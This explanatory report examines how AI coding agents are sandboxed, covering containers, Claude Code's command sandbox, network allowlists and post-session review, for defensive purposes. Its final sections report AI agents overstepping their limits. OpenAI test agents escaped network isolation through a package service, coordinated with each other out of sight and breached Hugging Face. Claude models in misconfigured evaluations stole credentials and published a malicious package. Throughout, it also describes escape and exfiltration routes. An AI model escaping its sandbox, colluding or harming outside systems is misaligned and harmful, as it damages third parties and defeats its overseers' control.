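There is little evidence on how often containers for coding agents have these weaknesses. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* associates the easiest faults to exploit with developer tools and quickly built agent prototypes. This suggests that these faults are not rare, but it does not show how often they occur.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers on the subject into 17 categories, none of which is about how often developers choose particular container settings. The survey covers research papers, so it would not include security companies' or container platforms' own counts.

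One paper in the survey measured how well developers configure a different safeguard, lists of forbidden commands. Researchers collected 1,709 of these lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass they tested. A similar study of containers looks feasible because many projects publish their `devcontainer.json` files. Researchers could count how many of these files request privileged mode or mount the Docker socket. The count would miss private repositories and settings that developers add on their own machines, and it would not show whether a coding agent ever ran in those containers.

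Most practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they grant permission more readily in an isolated environment. If that environment has the Docker socket mounted, a developer may approve commands more freely without being much safer.

### What a correct configuration leaves

Even with every recommended setting, data can leak through permitted connections. Anthropic warns that in bypass mode, a development container does not prevent a malicious project from sending out anything accessible inside the container, including the Claude Code login. The developer can't simply remove the login, because the agent needs a way to reach its model. A proxy outside the container could hold the login instead, though this takes extra work.

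Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code, since patched, that let a malicious repository extract data, including Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed that they trusted it. A container would have protected keys that were only on the host, but not an API key stored inside the container. Strict network rules might still have blocked some of the destinations to which that key could be sent.

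Anthropic therefore recommends using development containers only with trusted repositories. Trail of Bits, however, lists exploring untrusted repositories as one purpose of its container. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Trail of Bits is mainly concerned with protecting the host, while Anthropic's warning is about what the container holds.

By default, the Trail of Bits container stores the Claude and GitHub logins and allows all outgoing traffic, so a hostile project could send both logins anywhere. Trail of Bits advises users to restrict the network when code may have malicious dependencies. For an unknown repository, that restriction seems necessary, as do a new container for the project and a login with as little access as possible.

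"Trusted" is also a hard standard to apply. A developer who trusts their own project may still install hundreds of outside packages with it, and the agent may read a web page or bug report that contains injected instructions. Using a trusted repository lowers the chance of an attack but doesn't justify putting more credentials in the container.

The host's security depends on the software that creates the container as well as on the kernel that the host and container share. In 2024, developers patched a flaw in runc, which many container systems use to start containers. According to Rashidi, the flaw let a specially made container reach the host's files. Strict settings can reduce the ways to exploit such a flaw, but the remedy is to update the software promptly.

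A developer who suspects that a project has misused the container would need to delete the named volume as well as rebuild the container, because the volume keeps the login, settings and session history through a rebuild. They would also need to revoke the Claude login and any other token that was in the container, because an attacker's copies would otherwise keep working.

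## Claude Code's command sandbox and what runs outside it

A developer who finds a container too much trouble can turn on Claude Code's command sandbox by typing `/sandbox`. The developer doesn't have to build an image or mount a folder, because commands still use the real files and installed tools, with added restrictions. However, the sandbox covers less than a container does, because it restricts only shell commands and the processes they start.

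### How the operating system enforces the limits

Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux apply the limits when a command starts, and every process the command starts inherits them. Commands can write to the project and temporary folders, and to any others the user has added.

A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network. On Linux, its network namespace has no outside connection, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to a proxy. Claude Code runs this proxy outside the sandbox and checks the name of each destination against the user's lists. If it refuses a connection, it includes the blocked destination in the command's result, so the model receives the reason for the failure.

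These limits apply to the running process, so they hold whether the command came from a sensible plan, a mistake or an injected instruction. In the earlier `make clean` example, the sandbox would stop the script from deleting files elsewhere on the disk, even if nobody had read the script. It would not protect `notes.bak`, which is in the project folder, where commands have write access.

### The 84% figure

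Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that introduced the sandbox, reports that sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84% in internal use. The reduction comes from the auto-allow setting, which lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt. Users can also keep the ordinary prompts and use the sandbox as a second layer of protection.

With auto-allow on, Claude Code still asks about commands that match a specific "ask" rule, such as one for `git push`, and applies its usual permission checks to deletions that target critical folders.

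The 84% is self-reported. Anthropic doesn't give the number of employees or sessions, describe their work or explain how it counted prompts. It also says the reduction was achieved "safely" but gives no data on harm. A large reduction is still plausible, since most of the actions in OpenAI's Codex illustration also stayed inside the sandbox.

The figure also dates from October 2025, when Claude Code asked before running most commands, apart from a few harmless ones such as `echo`. In auto mode, the classifier replaces most of those prompts, so turning on the sandbox would probably remove far fewer. The sandbox would mainly help by limiting what a command can do when the classifier wrongly allows it.

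### Tools and helper programs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's file and web tools follow permission rules that the program itself checks, not the sandbox's limits. According to Anthropic's latest documentation, blocking a path for sandboxed commands does not stop the Read tool from opening it. The sandbox's network allowlist also does not limit the tool that fetches web pages.

A developer who blocks `~/.ssh` only in the sandbox settings could therefore think the agent can't read the keys when one of its tools still can. The University of Vermont warns its staff that a control on one of these routes does not automatically cover the other. It recommends a permission rule denying access to any path Claude should never touch. Claude Code also adds such rules to the sandbox's configuration, so one rule covers both routes.

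Hooks, local MCP servers and helper programs, such as one that supplies an API key, run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. In mid-2026 Anthropic wrote only that the sandbox covered shell commands, but the newest documentation lists these exceptions.

Some of these programs need access that the sandbox would block. For example, a server that connects the agent to a database needs the database login and a direct connection. But an agent that follows injected instructions can use such a server to act outside the sandbox, where only the permission rules and the server's own checks limit what it can do.

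A developer can enclose all these parts by running the whole agent program in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, the open-source package that Claude Code uses for its command sandbox. With the runtime, the developer doesn't have to set up a container. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, any of the three can serve as the boundary for bypass mode.

### What sandboxed commands can read

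In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that a system should deny access unless it is explicitly granted. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) argues that coding agents routinely invert this principle by starting with all of the user's access. Claude Code's sandbox follows the principle for writing files and largely for network connections, but not for reading files.

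By default, the sandbox leaves SSH keys, cloud credentials and environment variables readable, and this has not changed since mid-2026. In its newest documentation, Anthropic says the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block.

Allowing read access by default probably prevents many failures, because compilers and package managers read libraries and settings from all over the disk. Blocking `~/.ssh` stops Git from using the keys there to reach a server.

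Users now have more ways to restrict what commands can read. One setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading home directories and mounted volumes, except for the folders they are working in. Another lets the user list credential files and environment variables to hide from commands.

Users can also mask a credential. The command then receives a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value into requests to permitted destinations, so the command can use a token without being able to read it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes masking as "a grant of use, not a redaction". The agent can still delete branches if the masked token has permission to do so.

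Masking also needs careful configuration. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to insert the credential, and decryption requires an experimental setting. If the user doesn't specify where a credential may go, the proxy inserts it into requests to every permitted destination. Masking only part of a file requires a pattern that finds the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, by default commands on Linux can read the real file.

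With the default settings, only the network limits stop a command from sending out the keys it can read. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys. An early edition of its documentation, *Sandboxing*, also said that a prompt-injected agent could not send data to an attacker's server. Later editions call the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary". This more cautious wording seems right, because the earlier claims hold only if the agent's other tools are also restricted, the command stays inside the sandbox and every permitted destination is safe, which filtering by hostname can't guarantee.

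### When the sandbox is missing or incomplete

If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, though Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that it shows a warning. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment, and commands in an ordinary Windows session run unsandboxed.

This default keeps Claude Code usable on unsupported machines, but protection depends on the user noticing the warning. Missing it is worse in one respect than missing an approval prompt, because it affects every later command in the session. If auto-allow is on, the ordinary permission checks should still apply when the sandbox is missing, since Claude Code skips them only for sandboxed commands.

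On Linux, the sandbox can also start without an optional component that blocks Unix sockets, which programs use to communicate with other programs on the same machine. Without this component, a sandboxed command may be able to reach services outside the sandbox, and access to Docker's socket would effectively give it control of the host. In mid-2026, Anthropic wrote that sandboxed commands in WSL2 could not start Windows programs. The newest edition corrects this, since the block depends on the optional component.

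A developer can test the sandbox by asking Claude to run a command that creates a file in the home directory, outside the project. The command should fail. Typing the same command at Claude Code's `!` prompt does not reliably test the sandbox, because commands that users type there usually run outside it.

### Exceptions and retries

Docker and most database drivers don't work inside the sandbox, and on macOS, Git can't reach a server over SSH from inside it. Users can exclude such commands, which then run outside the sandbox under the normal permission rules. An exclusion removes every file and network restriction from the command, so Anthropic recommends adding a permitted folder or destination instead when that is enough.

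If a command that isn't on the list fails, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. According to the mid-2026 documentation, this retry required the user's approval. In the newest edition, the approval rules for interactive terminal sessions are more complicated.

| Permission mode | What happens to a retry outside the sandbox |
| --- | --- |
| Manual, or the mode that accepts file edits automatically | The user decides, in a prompt marked "unsandboxed" |
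| Auto mode | The classifier decides |
| Bypass mode | The command runs |
| `dontAsk` mode | Claude Code denies it |

An allow rule can also approve the retry without a prompt. Suppose a developer has permanently allowed `npm test`, and the tests fail in the sandbox because they need a database. The same rule lets Claude run them again with the developer's full access. The developer may have written the rule before turning on the sandbox and never considered this effect. Such rules are common, so this could affect many sandbox users. Users can add an "ask" rule for retries, which overrides the allow rule and forces a prompt.

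Bypass mode weakens the command sandbox further. Retries run without a prompt. Sandboxed commands can also connect to destinations that aren't on the network allowlist, unless the user has set the list to strict or specifically blocked the destination. The sandbox still stops some accidents in this mode, but it is a poor substitute for a boundary around the whole program.

In Manual mode, an exception to the sandbox usually relies on the user's attention, and the sandbox was meant to reduce that reliance. Approval also grants more access than the command needs. A test suite may need only one database connection, but approving its retry outside the sandbox gives it access to the whole disk and network.

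Showing users fewer prompts may not make them read the remaining ones more carefully. Anthropic's paid testers missed most planted commands even early in a session, and the people in Yan's experiment who saw fewer prompts did not refuse a larger share of the unauthorised requests.

Retry prompts appear just after a command has failed, when the user wants to finish the task. Many failures have an innocent cause, such as an incompatible tool, so users could learn to approve the prompts out of habit. But a retry prompt also shows the user that the command tried something the sandbox forbids. If an agent was asked only to tidy a project, a request to write elsewhere on the disk should look suspicious. No study here measured how often people notice a dangerous retry, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

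The sandbox is useful even if people read prompts no more carefully than before. Without it, every dangerous command that a user approves runs with full access. Many commands can run inside the sandbox, where a dangerous one doesn't get that access.

### Requiring the sandbox across a company

Companies can make the sandbox mandatory through managed settings, which an administrator delivers to every developer's machine. Anthropic gives this example:

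```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The first setting turns on the sandbox. The second makes Claude Code exit at startup if the sandbox can't run, instead of continuing without it. The third makes Claude Code ignore the model's requests to retry a command outside the sandbox. Together they close two of the gaps described above, because a missing package or a hasty approval can no longer remove the sandbox.

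They also cause some inconvenience. Claude Code won't start on native Windows, so developers there have to use WSL2 or a container. Docker and database commands will fail until somebody excludes them, and each excluded command then runs with full access.

Developers can still loosen much of the policy in their own settings. The table lists the changes they can make under the three settings and what an administrator can add to prevent them.

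| Change by the developer | Possible with the three settings | What prevents it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude more commands from the sandbox | Yes | No dedicated lock |
| Let commands write to more folders | Yes | No dedicated lock |
| Turn off all file restrictions | Yes | Any file restriction in the managed settings |
| Restore read access to a blocked folder | Yes | `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` |
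| Permit more network destinations | Yes | `allowManagedDomainsOnly` |

Turning off all file restrictions is the most serious of these changes and also the easiest to prevent. Anthropic suggests that administrators block commands from reading `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh`. Doing so protects the keys stored there and also prevents developers from turning off all file restrictions.

A project's repository has less control over the sandbox than a developer does. In mid-2026, Claude Code combined the sandbox exclusions from every settings file, including the repository's. Since version 2.1.285, if managed settings forbid retrying commands outside the sandbox, Claude Code ignores repository settings that would loosen the sandbox, so the repository can't exempt its own commands.

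Individual developers can get this protection by passing the no-retry setting when they start Claude Code, which is worth doing before opening an unfamiliar project. Putting the setting in their personal settings file doesn't provide the same protection, because a repository's other sandbox settings still apply.

The policy mainly protects the company from the agent and from hostile projects. It can't do much about a developer who wants to avoid it and who can run any command in a terminal outside Claude Code. The exclusions are a greater concern because they also apply to the agent. If a developer excludes all Docker commands to fix one failure, the exclusion stays in place for every later session.

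### Sandboxing in other coding agents

Other companies have made similar compromises. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes an agent that, by default, can ask to run a command on the host if it is incompatible with the sandbox. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lets administrators require a sandbox for its command-line program, but Windows users then can't run it. Cognition's documentation mentions a possible future mode that would stop users from changing the sandbox settings at all.

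Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agent programs in versions from July 2026. Only three had a built-in operating-system sandbox for use on the developer's machine.

| Approach | Agent programs |
| --- | --- |
| Built-in operating-system sandbox | Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code (off until the user turns it on) |
| Support for containers or other separate environments | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
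| No built-in sandbox | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi |

Unlike Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI also support sandboxing on Windows. Before running a command, Gemini CLI removes environment variables that look like credentials, such as those with "TOKEN" or "SECRET" in their names. Claude Code users have to list such variables or turn on a separate setting. Gemini CLI's approach protects people who never change their settings, but it could miss a secret with an unusual name or remove a harmless variable that a tool needs.

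Barbaste and colleagues had earlier noticed that the two largest programs they studied were also the two with sandboxes on all three major operating systems. This pattern did not hold in the larger sample, where Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code but no operating-system sandbox of its own. It relies instead on separate environments and on checks for dangerous commands and injected text. They therefore see sandboxing as a choice, though a demanding one, because a native sandbox takes thousands of lines of code.

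Pi's developers deliberately left out a built-in sandbox. They argue that a partial sandbox inside the agent program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Claude Code's exceptions partly support this argument, since a user could easily assume that no tool can access a blocked file. But leaving out the sandbox also removes protection that works. By default, Pi's tools run with the user's full permissions, and users who want isolation have to add an extension. Clear documentation and better defaults seem a more proportionate response to the risk of misunderstanding.

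The comparison describes how the programs are built and does not rank or benchmark them. Its description of Claude Code is based on a circulated snapshot of the source, so later versions may differ.

### How many users run a sandbox

The best survey evidence here on sandbox use comes from a small, informal study. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people before building a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped and 35 had never done so.

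Prasakis recruited through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech. About a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects the real adoption rate to be much lower. Even for a random sample of 68 people, the 95% confidence interval would be about 28% to 50%. Prasakis designed the questions alone and treats the results as anecdotal.

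The survey may also have missed some people who use a command sandbox. Current users mostly named Docker Sandboxes, full virtual machines and a separate tool called nono. Seven of the 35 people who had "never" used an isolated environment said their coding agent's built-in sandboxing was enough. Counting them as sandbox users would raise the total to 33 of 68, or 48.5%. But they may not all have turned it on, because the sandbox in Claude Code, the most common agent in the survey with 59 users, is off by default.

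Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered one, and only 4 had looked into one and found it too difficult. Current and former users reported more practical problems, especially with network connections, file sharing and setting up their tools again. The command sandbox avoids much of the setup and file-sharing work because commands use the host's tools and files. But it helps people who have never considered a sandbox only if it is on by default, as Codex's is.

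## Files written inside a sandbox and run outside it

A sandbox limits an agent's commands while they run, but the files they write stay in the project afterwards. When the developer later opens the project in an editor, builds it or commits the result outside the sandbox, each step can run code from the project with the developer's full permissions. The agent's work can therefore cause harm even if the agent never escaped the sandbox.

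A stronger boundary doesn't solve this, because the agent has to change the project to do its job. Docker Sandboxes, for example, run each agent in a microVM, but Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that when the developer shares the project folder directly, there is "no boundary between the agent's edits and your host filesystem."

A mistake by the agent is enough to cause damage. Suppose an agent rewrites the script behind `make clean` and gets a path wrong, so that the script tries to delete a folder elsewhere in the home directory. The deletion fails in the sandbox but succeeds when the developer later runs `make clean` in an ordinary terminal.

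Opening a project folder may be enough to run something the agent wrote, because some tools run project code without an explicit request. Zed's *Sandboxing* says the sandbox for the code editor's built-in agent does not cover the editor's Git client, ordinary terminal or language servers (background programs that analyse code). Some language servers run project code as part of their analysis, and some terminals run Git each time they show a prompt.

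### Protecting configuration files

An agent rarely needs to change the files that tell other tools what to run, so a sandbox can block writes to many of them. Anthropic's sandbox runtime does this while enclosing the whole agent program. The user chooses which folders the program may write to, but at the top level of the project, the runtime blocks changes to these files by default:

- Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set points, such as before a commit
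- Git's settings for the repository (the user can lift this block)
- `.mcp.json`, which lists MCP servers for the agent
- the folders that define Claude Code's custom commands and agents
- shell startup files, which run when a terminal opens

The protection is broader on macOS than on Linux. On macOS, the operating system checks each write as it happens, so the rules also cover subfolders and any repositories created during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected files once, at launch. The list reliably covers the top level of the project, and a limited search adds some copies in subfolders. It does not protect files created later.

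Anthropic therefore tells Linux users to review anything an unattended session created. Users on both systems should also review the paths they left writable. Claude Code needs write access to its own settings folder, and some files there can affect the next session, which may run without the sandbox. Users have to block writes to those files themselves.

Claude Code's command sandbox also protects most of the user's Claude Code settings and the `.vscode` and `.idea` folders, where editors store tasks. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit the protected files could give itself permissions or add a program that runs outside the sandbox. The runtime's documentation doesn't list the editor folders as protected, so people who use the runtime for unattended work should probably block writes to those too.

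Other companies protect different files. According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, Cursor always protects Git hooks, editor settings and the main agent settings, but its agent can write to the folders that hold its rules, commands and skills. The agent can therefore save useful instructions for later, but bad ones can persist too. Zed makes the repository's entire `.git` folder read-only to sandboxed commands, so its agent can't commit from inside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox allows commits and protects only the hooks and settings in that folder.

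### The 74-attack experiment

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) tests a stricter design in which the agent can't open project files itself. It sends each request to a separate program, which works out which file or command the request would actually affect, applies a set of rules and then carries out the action. A person must approve any write to a file that another tool is known to run, and each approval can be used only once.

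The test consisted of 74 scripted attacks, each assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent. All 74 succeeded when there was no defence.

| Defence | Blocked | Held for approval | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of allowed commands | 8 | 0 | 66 |
| The same list plus a command sandbox | 18 | 0 | 56 |
| Commey's full design | 58 | 14 | 2 |

The full design did much better, but 14 of the attacks were only held for approval, and nobody answered those requests in the test. A user who approved all of them could have let as many as 16 attacks through. The requests name the file or command that would be affected, which should make them easier to judge than an ordinary prompt, but Commey did not test how accurately people answer them.

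The figure of 18 comes from a sandbox that Commey built to imitate commercial ones, not from Claude Code or any other product. This sandbox lets commands write anywhere in the project, including to configuration files that Claude Code's sandbox protects, so Claude Code might have blocked more attacks. Some attacks also test features that the simpler defences don't attempt to provide, such as checking who sent a request. The attacks cover many problems besides files that run later, so the totals don't measure that problem alone.

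Commey built both the defence and the test, and while doing so found eight flaws in the design, fixed them and added checks for them to the evaluation. The final score therefore partly reflects problems the design had already been changed to handle. Ten of the attacks reproduce publicly disclosed incidents, which makes them a somewhat more independent test, and none of the ten succeeded against the full design. An outside team might still find attacks Commey did not think of.

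The stricter design also prevented some ordinary work. It allowed 43 of 46 single operations and 4 of 7 longer workflows on a small Python project to finish, while both simpler defences allowed all of them to finish. One reason is that it stops programs from starting other programs, which build tools do constantly. It also produced eight approval prompts in the 46 operations, or about one in six. A long session at that rate could easily cause approval fatigue.

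This design's rules name the files that particular tools run, so someone has to add a rule for each new tool. Someone also has to review edits to a `Makefile` or test. Commey acknowledges that no such rule can settle whether these edits are safe, because changing those files is part of the agent's normal work.

### What NVIDIA's red team requires

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory and recommends six more.

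| Mandatory | Recommended |
| --- | --- |
| Limit network connections to known destinations | Block reads outside the project |
| Block writes outside the project | Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts |
| Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are | Give the sandbox its own kernel |
| | Ask for approval every time an action needs an exception |
| | Keep secrets out of the agent's reach |
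| | Clear out old code and secrets from the sandbox |

NVIDIA says the agent should not be able to change its application's configuration files even with the user's approval, so the user has to edit them by hand. This removes the risk that a tired user approves a harmful change, but it also means the agent can't finish a task such as adding an MCP server to a project.

Neither list includes separate working copies or a review of the agent's changes. NVIDIA may still consider them necessary, since its guidance leaves users to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output. A harmful line in a build script could well count as such output, and the three mandatory controls would not stop the developer from running it.

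Making configuration files read-only can also interfere with Git. If another branch contains a different version of a protected file, `git merge` or `git checkout` may fail in Claude Code's sandbox because Git can't replace the file. Claude may then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Anthropic says the user can approve this or run the command in another terminal. The second option is closer to NVIDIA's rule.

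On Linux, Claude Code protects a file that doesn't exist yet by putting a temporary empty file in its place. If the session is killed before Claude Code removes these placeholders, later attempts to save settings can fail. The `claude doctor` command lists them so the user can delete them. The fault is minor, but users who don't know its cause may turn off the protection.

### Working in a separate copy

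A separate working copy keeps the agent's changes away from the developer's tools until the developer brings them in. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* compares four arrangements. One uses a Git worktree, a second folder where the developer can work on another branch of the same repository.

| Where the agent works | When changes reach the developer's files | Can the agent use Git? |
| --- | --- | --- |
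| The developer's project folder | Immediately | Yes |
| A worktree on the host | Immediately, in the worktree's folder | No |
| A clone inside the sandbox | After the developer fetches a branch and checks it out or merges it | Yes |
| A sandbox with no project folder from the host | After the developer pulls the work from a Git server | Yes |

A worktree separates the agent's edits from the developer's current work, but the edited files are still on the host, where an editor or build tool can run them. How separate they are also depends on the product. Docker doesn't give the agent access to the main repository's `.git` folder, so Git doesn't work. Claude Code's command sandbox lets commands write to most of that folder to allow commits, so a mistake with branches can affect the main repository.

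A clone inside the sandbox offers better protection, much like the agent's separate copy in Winninger's strict container. Fetching the agent's branch doesn't put the new files in the developer's project folder, so the developer can read the changes before an editor or build tool acts on them. Git also doesn't transfer hooks or local settings when it fetches a branch, so any that the agent added stay in the sandbox.

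The developer has to fetch and merge the work, and can't watch edits appear in the editor as they could with a shared folder. Deleting the sandbox also deletes any work that nobody has fetched or pushed. These drawbacks are minor for an overnight task but more annoying when the developer and the agent are working on the same file.

As in Winninger's setup, the agent can still read `.env`, because Docker mounts the original repository read-only. The clone also doesn't make the code safe to run. Once the developer merges a faulty build script, it runs with the same permissions as any other script in the project.

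### Sandboxing the editor

If the editor's tools also run inside the sandbox, project code that they start has only the sandbox's access. A development container already runs the terminal and build tools this way. In the `make clean` example, running the faulty script in the container's terminal would not delete a folder that exists only on the host.

This works only if the developer always uses the tools in the container. A developer who edits and builds there but commits from a terminal on the host will run the project's Git hooks on the host. Running Git in the container avoids that, but it may give the agent access to a login for the Git server.

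### A review after an unattended session

Suppose a developer leaves Claude Code running overnight in a development container to format a project's code consistently and add missing tests. The project folder is mounted from the host. The developer first commits all current work. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* recommends this because it gives a clean baseline for comparison. The developer also copies the `.git` folder's hooks and settings, since Git doesn't keep a history of them.

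In the morning, the developer uses a simple file viewer on the host to check those hooks and settings before opening the project in an editor or running Git there, because Git's settings can name programs for Git to run. The developer then compares the project with the baseline commit and lists the new and ignored files.

| What to inspect | When it can run | Does `git diff` show the change? | What the developer finds |
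| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hooks and settings in `.git` | During commits and other Git commands | No | A new hook that formats code before each commit |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | When Claude Code next starts | No, because Git normally ignores this file | A new allow rule for the formatter |
| New files | When another file or tool calls them | Not until someone adds them to Git | Six tests and a formatting script |
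| `Makefile` and `package.json` | During a build or installation | Yes | `make clean` now also deletes `reports/` |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | When the project opens | Yes, if Git tracks the file | No change |
| `.github/workflows/` | After a push to the Git server | Yes, if Git tracks the file | No change |

A plain `git diff` would have shown only one of these four changes. It covers files that Git already tracks, so it misses new ones, and Docker warns that it doesn't show hooks. If the agent had committed its work, `git diff` might have shown nothing, so the developer compares the project with the baseline commit instead.

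None of the changes is malicious. The agent probably added the hook to keep the code formatted, but the developer didn't ask for it, and it would have run on the host at every commit. The developer removes the hook and the allow rule, checks that `reports/` contains only generated files, and reads the tests and formatting script. The developer then does the first build and test run inside the container, in case they missed something.

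The developer should finish these checks before pushing the branch, even if the push is only to open a pull request. A push can start automated jobs on the Git server, and those jobs may have access to passwords or deployment tools that the container did not have.

Docker recommends treating the agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. This is hard to do after a long session, when the developer may have thousands of lines to read and their attention is likely to decline, as it does with approval prompts. A script could compare the hooks and settings with the saved copies, leaving the developer more time to review the build files, tests and source code.

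## Network allowlists and the test incidents of July 2026

Reviewing an agent's changes can catch a bad hook or build script, but it can't retrieve a file the agent has already sent to someone else. To prevent such leaks, a sandbox has to limit network connections while the agent is working.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys, and that without file limits, it could tamper with system resources to gain network access. For example, it could change a program that the developer later runs outside the sandbox, where the network is open.

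Network limits also protect against remote control. NVIDIA's red team points out that a program on the developer's machine can connect to an attacker's server and let the attacker operate the machine through that connection.

### How an allowlist works

A network allowlist is a list of the destinations a sandboxed program may contact, and the sandbox blocks all others. This approach, called default-deny, is safer than a list of forbidden sites because nobody can list every server an attacker might use.

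The network allowlist in Claude Code's command sandbox starts empty. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that when a user permits a new host, Claude Code adds it to the list for future commands. NVIDIA advises asking every time an action needs an exception, which would rule this out. It also recommends a tightly scoped allowlist to reduce the number of prompts. A developer can follow both recommendations by choosing the permanent entries in advance and requiring approval each time for any other connection.

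A single entry can cover many hosts if it contains a wildcard, such as `*.example.com`. Users can block particular hosts within that group.

### What filtering by hostname misses

Claude Code's proxy checks only the hostname, the name of the server a program requests. Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, and by default the proxy forwards this traffic without decrypting it, so it cannot inspect what the program sends.

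If the allowlist includes `github.com` so that the agent can fetch code, the proxy permits both a command that downloads a public library and one that uploads `.env` to a stranger's repository, because both connect to the same domain. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as this one can let data leak. Limiting a token to one repository doesn't prevent the upload, because the proxy can't identify which account a command is using.

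The hostname may also be misleading, because the program making the request supplies it. According to Anthropic, code in the sandbox could use this to reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist. A company can reduce the risk by running its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Programs in the sandbox then have to trust that proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read any password or private file that passes through it. For a developer working alone, keeping the allowlist short and specific is probably more practical.

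Even looking up a hostname sends data off the machine, to a DNS server that translates the name into an address. Attackers can use these lookups to extract data, so NVIDIA recommends allowing them only through designated trusted servers.

A hostname filter also cannot control what a permitted service does after receiving a request, which was the weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

### OpenAI's package service

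In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to have no internet access broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models' sandboxes were allowed to contact Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted itself, to install software. Artifactory had its own internet connection for downloading packages, and the models exploited flaws in it to make it contact other addresses on their behalf.

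Agents first reached the internet this way on May 26, during a training run. On July 4, heavy agent activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team then removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The service was back by July 8 with tighter access controls, but agents regained internet access through it that day.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The agents began looking for help on outside systems, and on July 11 and 12 they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

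Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21.

The package service also let the agents communicate, although each was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They needed only the permissions for installing packages. A shared service on an allowlist can therefore connect sandboxes to each other as well as to the outside.

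METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and focused mostly on the period from July 7 to 13. They did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier incidents.

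The flaws in the package service were at first part of the sandbox's residual risk, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the flaws were previously unknown. That description is less convincing for July, because OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of trouble.

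OpenAI says it has since built network controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from giving an agent internet access. It also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

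### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

All six used environments from Irregular, a company that builds evaluations for Anthropic. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models therefore had no network boundary to break through.

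| Model | Runs | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from a real company with the same name as the fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems ran, then used one company's stolen credentials |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real |

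Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the activity either. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar criticised the company for taking roughly three months to detect an incident from April.

In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It found the case only in August, and this brought the total to seven runs. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

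In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models repeatedly described the real internet as part of the simulation. It now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were too willing to risk harm to finish the task. But it still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

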